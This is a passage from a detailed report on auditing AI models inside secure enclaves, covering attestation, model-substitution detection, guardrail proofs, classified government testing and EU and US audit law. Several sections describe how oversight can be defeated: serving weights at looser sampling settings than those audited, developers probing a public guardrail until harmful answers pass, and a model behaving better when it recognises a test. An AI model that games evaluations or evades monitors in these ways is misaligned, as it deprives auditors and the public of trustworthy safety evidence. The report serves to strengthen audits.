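Some of these changes improve safety, and a provider that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to add a filter the same day, without waiting for an auditor. Gloria Z also observes that frequent releases and changing demand require flexible computing, so freezing what a company runs is unlikely to meet the industry's needs. A public list of versions, each with its own audit date and result, would accommodate these changes better than a single approved hash. Customers could then see that the current version has a new filter and has not been audited yet.

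### One case in which the hash matches

An auditor gives a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help. It uses the sampling settings from Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest next token. At temperature $T$, it picks token $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. Top-p makes the model choose only from the likeliest tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach the given total probability.

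Suppose, for simplicity, that the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and that for each request the probability is 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for complying. The odds of a refusal are then 9 to 1 at temperature 1, and they rise to $9^{1/0.3}$, or about 1,500 to 1, at temperature 0.3. The top-p setting then excludes the complying token entirely, because the probability of the refusing token alone exceeds 0.75. The model therefore refuses all 1,000 requests, and the enclave signs a perfect score.

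The provider serves the same weights at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The serving enclave computes the same $h_W$, so every customer's check passes. The model now complies with about 100 of the 1,000 requests. Someone who makes the same request ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

Neither signature is false in this case. To expose the difference, the audit statement has to include the sampling settings and the system prompt as well as the weights. Many APIs let customers choose the temperature for each request, so the auditor should test the whole range on offer, and the serving software should reject values outside it.

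### Attesting the rest of the system

Developers of confidential AI services already measure more than the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment in which attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the program packages it may run, their start-up commands and the storage they can reach. The model server starts only after the GPU has passed its own check. Attestation of this kind would catch a start-up option that compresses the weights, but not settings that arrive with each request.

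A record for each answer can cover those. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The record contains hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. An applicant who appeals could have an independent board check that the agency used the declared rules on the whole application. Bicakci also cites a Microsoft Azure service that publishes the approved versions of its model, serving software and system prompt.

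Much of the serving software is proprietary, so customers can't rebuild it from source to see what code its hash represents. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes two enclave jobs that start from the same secret source code. The first compiles the source and signs a statement linking it to the compiled program's hash. The second runs automated checks on the source, such as looking for known kinds of error or feeding it random inputs, and signs the results. A customer could then confirm that the serving program came from code that passed those checks, without seeing the code. The customer still depends on someone having chosen checks that would find the relevant faults.

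### Checking the model from its answers

If the provider won't serve its model from an enclave, outsiders can try to detect a substituted model from its answers. Cai and colleagues found this very hard when the substitute is a compressed copy of the original. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four open models from text written by compressed copies, and accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because it may identify its family correctly but can rarely report its size or whether it has been compressed.

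*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results for substitutions that affect only some requests. Its method checks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. Honest companies serve the same model with different settings, and a cruder test could mistake those differences for cheating. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a different model wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the method had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 test settings. A positive result is a useful reason to investigate but is too uncertain to prove misconduct.

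The honest services in those tests ran open-weight models. An auditor of a proprietary model has no copy to compare the service against, but the enclave could supply reference answers. The auditor could include some disposable prompts in the audit, keep the answers, and later send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts. The auditor should never use its secret test questions for this.

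*AI Identity* (2026) describes another approach, SVIP, which turns a model's internal signals into evidence of which model produced an answer. This could be more sensitive than reading the text, but the provider would have to build it into the service.

### Proof of execution and proof of safety

Even a complete chain from audit to answer proves only that certain programs ran on certain data. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) show how easily people could mistake this for proof of safety. They built a system for developers who want to prove that their AI agent uses a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or actions. An enclave first measures the public guardrail code, then loads the developer's private agent. With each response, the enclave can sign a statement covering the guardrail's measurement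 and a hash of the request and answer.

The system caught all ten attempts to change the guardrail's code and all 200 attempts to alter a signature or an answer. Running the agent and guardrail in the enclave took 25 to 38 per cent longer, and each signature added about a tenth of a second.

The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples. The rest could have reached users with a valid proof attached. A malicious developer could make this worse by testing against the public guardrail until harmful answers got through. The enclave also doesn't measure the developer's agent, which might bypass the guardrail if a flaw let it run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

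Jin and colleagues' experiment also could not verify the model's identity. The enclave called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the signature covered the program that asked for a verdict but not the model that gave it. They leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

An audit score has the same limits. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, only 1.78 per cent of ToxicChat prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. A sample of 500 prompts would contain about nine. A model that resisted all nine could still fail on up to 28 per cent of similar attempts, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Its attestation would be just as valid as one for a test with thousands of jailbreaks.

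Running the same serving software in the audit and in deployment prevents the provider from loading a more cautious program just for the test. But a model that recognises a test from its wording can still behave better than usual, even with identical weights and software. The auditor can make tests harder to recognise by writing prompts that resemble customers' real questions and mixing them with harmless ones.

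## Auditing with classified test material or classified systems

Unlike the owners of the prompts in the Gemini pilots, an official with classified prompts cannot decide for themselves that an enclave is safe enough, because the law determines who may read the prompts and which computers may process them.

Classification affects two kinds of audit. In the first, a government wants to put classified questions, for instance about nuclear weapons, to a company's commercial model. In the second, the AI system itself, or an agency's use of it, is classified, and the person who is supposed to oversee it has no security clearance.

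### What classification requires besides secrecy

The main US rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from ISOO, the federal office that oversees classification. Officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its disclosure could damage national security. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of important systems, and must be owned by, controlled by or produced for the government.

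Companies that handle classified information follow a separate set of regulations, 32 CFR Part 117. These regulations, the executive order and the encryption rules affect an audit in several ways.

| Requirement | What it means | Effect on an enclave audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | An agency decides that a person is eligible, and the person signs a nondisclosure agreement | Most of the provider's engineers can't help to debug the test |
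| Need to know | Even a cleared person must need the particular information | A cleared engineer still can't browse the questions |
| Authorised system | An agency approves a computer system before it processes classified data | The machine needs approval before the questions arrive |
| Approved storage | An agency approves the contractor's storage of classified material | An ordinary cloud data centre won't do |
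| Approved encryption | The National Security Agency (NSA) approves the methods that protect classified data in transit or in storage | A standard encrypted connection to the enclave may not qualify |
| Marking | Whoever extracts or summarises classified information carries its markings over to the new document | The audit report may be classified too |

A company can't meet these rules just by hiring one cleared person. Employees get no access until the agency has cleared both them and the company, according to the regulations as reprinted on CustomsMobile. Before a contractor sends critical nuclear weapon design information to another cleared site, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires it to confirm that the site is authorised for that category.

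Nuclear weapons also have their own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. No official has to classify the data first, and it doesn't matter who produced it. A commercial model that generated an accurate weapon design could therefore, in principle, produce Restricted Data without access to any government document. No court has finally settled how far the act can restrict private people's own work.

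Britain has three classification levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Staff normally need security check clearance for regular access to Secret material and the more intrusive developed vetting for Top Secret. They must also have a need to know. Since 2023, the Ministry of Defence has been replacing one-off accreditation of computer systems with an approach called Secure by Design. Under it, the people who run a project manage its security risks throughout its life, and a responsible person still has to accept those risks.

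### Why attestation does not replace accreditation

No US, British or German authority appears to have publicly accepted an enclave as the boundary for classified data on a machine it hasn't otherwise accredited. An agency could have done so secretly, but an outside auditor can't count on that.

Germany has studied a closely related question, whether public clouds could safely process information at VS-NfD, the lowest German classification level. In September 2023 its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) awarded the contract for the €466,200 study, *Projekt 596* (2023), which required the contractor to analyse the threats, assess the clouds' defences and describe the remaining risk. BSI doesn't appear to have published any approval based on the study. Edgeless Systems, a German company that sells enclave software and would presumably mention an approval, writes only that processing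 data up to this level "could" become possible.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one reason evaluation data might have to stay confidential. But the agreement covers research that may inform voluntary standards, and the example it gives is measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity. A separate NIST report recommends confidential computing, the general name for enclave technology, to protect data that AI programs process in the cloud. Neither document authorises running classified test questions on a rented GPU. *Confidential computing* (2025), from the Swiss government's cyber security centre (NCSC), is more reserved and describes secure processing on a cloud company's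 machines as "a core challenge".

An attestation report can't replace accreditation because it covers much less. A chip can measure its firmware and software, but a contractor seeking authorisation must also appoint a trained security manager, brief the users, inspect its own systems at least once a year and prepare for emergencies. The report also wouldn't show whether someone had left the server room unlocked, which would make it easier to carry out the physical attacks that manufacturers don't promise to stop.

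Accreditation also requires a responsible official to weigh the evidence and accept the remaining risk on the government's behalf. An attestation report can be useful evidence, since the rules require contractors to monitor a system after its approval and identify changes that may require a new approval. A changed measurement would reveal some of those changes immediately. When BSI approves a product for classified data, the approval covers one exact version under stated conditions of use. A changed version needs a new evaluation, though usually only of the parts that changed and affect security. An enclave whose firmware needs several security updates a year would therefore need frequent evaluations.

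An enclave would need approval to process classified prompts, even though governments already let encrypted secrets cross the public internet. Under the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, for example, agencies can protect secrets with two independent layers of commercial encryption. That data stays encrypted until it reaches an approved system at the other end. In an audit, the enclave would be the other end, because its processor has to decrypt a prompt before a model can answer it.

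### An enclave inside an accredited room

The agency could instead put an enclave in a room it has already accredited. The walls and guards would protect the questions, and the enclave would protect the provider's weights from the agency. One possible procedure follows.

1. The agency installs a machine that has never held classified data and gives it a temporary outside connection.
2. The provider checks the attestation and sends its encrypted weights, followed by the key.
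3. Staff permanently disconnect the machine from the outside.
4. The agency loads its classified questions and runs the test.
5. An official reviews the result before any of it leaves the room.
6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its copy of the weights. The agency keeps the machine or destroys it.

The timing of the provider's last check matters because an attestation report can leak secrets. Software in the enclave can put any data in the report's 64-byte data field. The field normally holds a hash, which looks random, so a security officer couldn't tell a genuine hash from an encrypted piece of a classified question. If the provider makes its last check before the questions arrive, the report can't leak them, but the provider can't ask for a new report later.

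Disconnecting the machine also makes redacted code less dangerous, because the code couldn't send the questions over a network. The output limits are still necessary, though, and the security officials who authorise the system may well refuse code they can't read.

Defence and intelligence agencies have long used devices called cross-domain solutions to enforce rules on what may pass between networks of different classification. Such a device could check that the result is a number in an agreed range, but not whether the number itself is secret, so step 5 needs a person.

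As with any machine at the auditor's site, the agency could still copy the weights by attacking the hardware. A provider might accept that risk with its own government, particularly if it already supplies models to that government under contract, but probably not with a foreign one.

### How governments test models now

The published arrangements rely on secure government facilities, contracts and cleared staff. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

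Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the models in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, and it does not specify whether a company installs its weights on government machines or gives the testers some other form of access.

A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave the security agencies a larger role. It calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The terms must include protection for the developer's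 intellectual property, which an enclave on a government site could help provide.

The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tests it had failed, and its engineers would have to guess what to fix.

According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, and to take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing models internally. These claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, but the Office of Senator Budd (2026) was worried enough to write to two White House officials about them. In September, the government released 132 pages about its secret framework after the group Protect Democracy requested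 the records and sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as "very partly" revealed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money, though they do depend on the Defense Department. They would still be a good place to try an enclave in an accredited room.

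Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute at the time of the 2024 pilot, also works closely with companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An article for CEPA, a think tank, argues that such institutes are valuable partly because they have national security information that AI companies lack. It reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. It also says that AISI publishes its methods and findings, including an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos within a week. The two governments may do similar work in secret, but AISI has published much more for outsiders to examine.

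An easier option is to write test questions that are private but not classified. CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale kept the questions private and tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half of them correctly. The best model scored about 67 per cent. Classification would not prevent a set like this from being used in a commercial enclave. For now, government tests of this kind are the best suited to double-blind evaluation.

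### The nuclear classifier

One project did useful work across the classification barrier without an enclave. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

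NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude. The NNSA and Anthropic then decided to build a classifier, a program that would separate harmless conversations, such as a student asking how a reactor works, from concerning ones, such as someone trying to develop a weapon. Anthropic needed to know what worries a weapons expert to build a good classifier, but the NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge. The NNSA would ideally have looked at real conversations to test the classifier, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy.

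The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial conversations, some concerning and some harmless, to use in place of real ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these conversations through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

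The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Anthropic gives no breakdown, but these figures imply one. If a share $s$ of the prompts was concerning, the only mistakes were the 5.2 per cent of those that it missed, so

$$1 - 0.052\,s = 0.962 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.73$$

For a round total of 300 prompts, the results would be roughly these:

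| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning (219) | 208 | 11 |
| Harmless (81) | 0 | 81 |

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that the classifier would leave legitimate discussions alone, although Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that it would. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have a 44 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 81 prompts, and even a rate of 3.6 per cent would be consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. If 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations in live use were concerning, wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real cases.

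Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had switched the classifier on for part of Claude's traffic. There, it did raise false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent or how many got through.

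The test was also less independent than a double-blind one. Anthropic wrote the classifier and most of the prompts, and refined the classifier between rounds. The NNSA could make a harder test by writing its own classified prompts and running a copy of the finished classifier on them at an accredited site. Anthropic would risk much less by handing over this small classifier than by handing over Claude's weights.

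Still, for many audits the NNSA's approach is more practical than special hardware. Experts shared what they knew in the least sensitive form that would still be useful. The drawback is that nobody outside the NNSA can tell what the list leaves out.

### When the result is a secret too

A published score can reveal a classified answer even if the provider never sees the questions. Suppose that anyone can ask a public model which of eight materials is best for some part of a weapon. The model names one, and a sceptical reader gives it an even chance of being right. The government then publishes the model's score of 39 out of 40 on classified questions about that part. The reader now has good reason to put the chance at over 97 per cent. The score comes close to officially confirming the model's answer, even though nobody has published a classified question or answer.

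Results that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the standard for classification. One score for one model might be publishable, while a table of scores for 12 models on 30 weapons topics would show which model is most useful for each topic.

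An audit can start unclassified and end up classified. If a government contractor produces something it believes needs classification, it must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. An auditor working under a government contract could therefore have a sensitive result on a rented cloud machine. The auditor should ask the agency before the run which outputs the enclave may release.

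Who may read a classified report depends on the reader.

| Reader | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Staff of another US agency | They have clearance and a need to know, and the originating agency has not reserved the right to approve each transfer |
| The provider's engineers | The agency clears both the company and the engineers, who need the findings for their work; the company has approved storage |
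| A foreign safety institute | The US government authorises the disclosure under arrangements between the two governments |
| An outside researcher, a customer or the public | The agency releases an unclassified version |

The last row includes most of the people an audit is supposed to reassure. When only a small part of a document is classified, the order does tell agencies to put that part in a separate annex if practicable, so that the rest can circulate. It also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But only people who already have authorised access can challenge a classification through the internal procedure. Everyone else can ask for a declassification review and, if that fails, appeal to a panel of senior officials. According to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half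 of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

### When the audited system is classified

An agency may instead have a classified AI system that an uncleared auditor wants to test. Suppose a defence ministry uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports, and an outside auditor has written 500 questions to measure how often the model invents facts. An enclave could in principle run the model on the questions and release only whether the error rate was below 2 per cent.

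The agency would have to authorise the auditor's program to run on a classified system, so it would almost certainly insist on reading the code and probably the questions. The auditor would lose most of its secrecy and could check very little. The auditor might not be allowed to know where the machine is, who has access to it or what the model is for.

Even a hash of the weights could reveal which model the ministry is running. If it is an unmodified commercial model, the company that made it could recognise the hash. The ministry can avoid this by appending a long, secret random number $r$ to the weights and publishing $H(W \,\|\, r)$. This hash still commits the ministry to one set of weights, and the ministry can reveal $r$ to a cleared inspector later.

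Sending a cleared inspector is usually simpler than using an enclave. The inspector can see the real system, ask the agency why it uses the system as it does, and write a classified report with a public summary. The public then has to trust one more person, but accepting a passing result from a machine that no outsider can examine would require at least as much trust.

### Information barriers in warhead inspection

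Arms control experts have spent decades on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead before the owner dismantles the warhead. Measuring the container's radiation in detail would confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light.

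In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to develop such devices for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Each device would check a few properties, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The partners built and demonstrated prototypes, but the initiative ended in 2002 without putting them to use on either country's weapons material.

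Each side must approve the device for a different reason. The owner of the warhead, whom inspectors call the host, must certify that the device is safe and leaks nothing. The inspector must authenticate it, which means confirming that it really measures the object and has no hidden switch that turns on the green light. These two tasks conflict. After a measurement, the host won't let the inspector take the device away, because its memory might contain secrets. But if the host keeps it, the inspector can't examine the device that produced the result.

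A partial solution is to build $n$ identical devices and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and take the others home to dismantle. If the inspector can recognise tampering, a host that has tampered with two or more devices will be caught. A host that has tampered with only one escapes if the inspector chooses that device for the measurement, which has a probability of $1/n$, or 10 per cent with ten devices. An auditor could do the same with a batch of servers, but dismantling nine GPU machines would be expensive, and finding a malicious change among a modern chip's billions of transistors may be beyond any auditor.

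Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to make authentication easier by designing a barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn anything about how to make one. In a 2009 exercise, the partners used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, much as the 2024 enclave pilot used GPT-2 in place of Claude. The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could develop the equipment and rehearse an inspection together, but full confidence in the electronics was much harder to achieve.

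Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the amount of electronics that inspectors have to trust. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never record the secret at all. Suppose a real warhead would add $N_i$ counts to detector $i$. The host secretly loads that detector with $M - N_i$ counts in advance, where $M$ is a number both sides know. After a measurement of a real warhead, every detector shows

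$$(M - N_i) + N_i = M$$

apart from random variation, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake would produce a visible pattern. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the container and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. A Princeton team later demonstrated the principle with blocks of ordinary metal.

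Moritz Kütt and Glaser instead built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. A chip designed and made so long ago is unlikely to contain a backdoor meant for warhead inspections, and the 6502 is simple enough for experts to examine in detail. In an AI audit, such a chip could do the final check on each result but could not run the model.

No treaty has used these devices in routine inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile but did not use information barriers to confirm that the warheads were real. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, so governments have no agreed inspection that would require them to finish the equipment.

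## Fitting an enclave audit to audit, privacy and export law

Most audits involve no classified material, but other laws still apply to them. Governments have begun to require audits of the largest AI developers and to give regulators a right to test models. An auditor or provider that uses an enclave therefore needs to know whether the result will meet the legal requirements. Neither the EU's new rules on testing models nor the audit clause of the Illinois law mentions enclaves. According to MINT Research's summary, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

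### What the European Commission may demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main ways to examine a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots. Article 91 lets the Commission request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

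An enclave is little help with a request for documents. The Commission could also request the report of an earlier enclave audit, and the provider would have to hand it over if the Commission needed it. An audit contract therefore can't promise that nobody else will read the report.

Enclaves are better suited to testing a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the European Commission decides what access the provider must give. It can ask for access to the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and anything else the provider's employees can reach. The provider must ensure that no technical constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

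The Commission could therefore choose an enclave, but a provider couldn't insist on one. If the Commission wanted to train the model further to see which dangerous abilities emerged, an enclave that returned only test scores would prevent this and so would probably break the rule. The provider has a stronger case for an enclave if the Commission only wants to run a fixed set of questions, since the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider could propose one during the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may hold before requesting access.

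A provider can redact a function to hide it from a private auditor, but the Commission could use its right to source code to demand to read it. If an enclave test were part of the Commission's own evaluation, one expert could read the redacted function and confirm that it didn't leak the questions, without showing the code to the rest of the team.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed for confidentiality. The Commission would have to trust the provider to comply over an ordinary API, but an enclave's measured configuration could include the logging setting, so the Commission could check it.

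In return, Article 78 binds the authorities and their experts to confidentiality. Recital 167, which explains the purpose of this duty, mentions "intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets". *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the act as sending sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. An enclave goes further because nobody on the testing side has to read the weights.

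Companies can also claim too much secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that calling a system's basic functions proprietary can obstruct the act's transparency duties. Enclaves weaken one argument for secrecy, that independent testers must see a model's weights.

### The EU Code of Practice

Providers can follow a voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's safety chapter requires companies that sign to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is comparably safe to one already proven safe or the company can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. They are entitled to adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning, and versions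 with the fewest safeguards.

An enclave that released only a total score wouldn't provide this. One that analysed the activations and released the findings might, though the two sides could disagree about whether that counts as access.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives examples of rigorous testing that support both sides of this argument. One is preventing the use of test data in training, which favours hiding the questions. Another is inspecting the model's outputs in detail, which a score alone doesn't allow. The Gemini pilot, in which AVERI alone graded the answers, fits both examples.

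The code's definition of independence may be harder to satisfy. An evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. Google hosted the Gemini pilot and verified the attestation, so AVERI arguably depended on Google's operations. An auditor that used a neutral cloud and verified the attestation itself would have a better claim to independence.

### State laws in the United States

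The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have similar laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that only Illinois requires an audit.

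The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. Much of this involves records, internal controls and the responsibilities of senior staff, so an enclave test couldn't satisfy the law by itself. But the framework has to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promised double-blind tests in its framework, the auditor would have to check that it ran them, and the signed attestation reports would be good evidence.

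The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may impose security protocols, including on-site review and "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". The act doesn't limit developers to the protocols it lists, so a developer could probably require an enclave for some of the work. The developer could also load a model into an enclave without triggering the disclosures required for a release, because sharing a model for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the act.

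The act gives the auditor's secrets much less protection. The developer receives the full audit report and may redact the published version to protect its own trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the act doesn't list the auditor's trade secrets as a reason to redact. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from public records requests. The developer can still read any test questions in the report, so the auditor should leave them out.

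The act also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the rule doesn't cover the host, so a cloud company that owned part of the developer could still run the machine.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by the Illinois, California and New York laws. A developer could use an enclave audit to support its public statements about outside testing under California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), but neither law requires this.

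### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares the Illinois audit with those required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Another provision of the act is closer to an enclave. It lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, to study risks to society. Under detailed rules in force since October 2025, a national regulator decides how researchers get the data, and one option is a "secure processing environment". EU law defines this as a physical or virtual environment whose operator can supervise everything users do with the data, including what they download.

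Lawmakers could copy much of this for AI audits. The definition specifies what the environment must do but not which technology it must use, so a new generation of chips wouldn't make it outdated. The regulator chooses the method, and a platform that objects because of trade secrets has to propose another way to give access.

A secure processing environment normally protects only the platform's data. If the platform ran the environment, it could watch the researchers' work. A law on double-blind audits would have to replace the supervising operator with a program that both sides had approved.

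### Keeping evidence that the auditor never saw

The Illinois auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. In financial auditing, these require records that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work and its conclusions. After an enclave audit, the auditor can keep its prompts, the answers, the approved code and the attestation report. It can keep only a hash of the weights, which isn't enough to rerun a test, so the provider has to keep the tested version and agree to load it again if someone disputes the result. The Illinois act requires the developer to keep the audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but this duty doesn't cover the weights.

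An audit report may be needed as evidence years after the test. The European Commission normally has five years to fine a provider for an infringement, and new investigative steps can restart that period, up to a total of ten years. By then, someone might have extracted the chip's signing key and be able to forge a report with an old date. The auditor should put a hash of the genuine report in a public log on the day of the test, so that anyone can later confirm that the report existed before the key was stolen.

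Under the EU code, providers must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after a model's release, but a provider can't describe test questions it never saw. The code accepts the secure release of test data to the AI Office as one way to show that a result is reproducible, so the auditor could deposit its questions with the AI Office.

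Questions that become part of a Commission case may still reach people working for the provider. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the evidence without redactions, but they can't be its employees or pass the material on to it. The Commission may withhold a document in exceptional cases and generally doesn't have to disclose its own confidential material, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

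An auditor could therefore submit enough questions to prove the case and withhold the rest. The Commission also chooses the technical means of disclosure, so it could let the provider's experts rerun the test in an enclave and check the grading without taking a copy of the test.

### Reporting a dangerous finding

Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent in three of 1,000 answers, but the enclave releases only a total score of 99.7 per cent. If nobody may open the transcripts, nobody will find out about those three answers. If only the auditor can read them, the developer's legal deadlines may not start, because they run from when the developer learns of an incident.

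| Event | Deadline under the EU code | Deadline under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | 5 days | 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| The model causes a death | 10 days | 72 hours, if the developer lost control of the model or the death was part of a catastrophe |
| An incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

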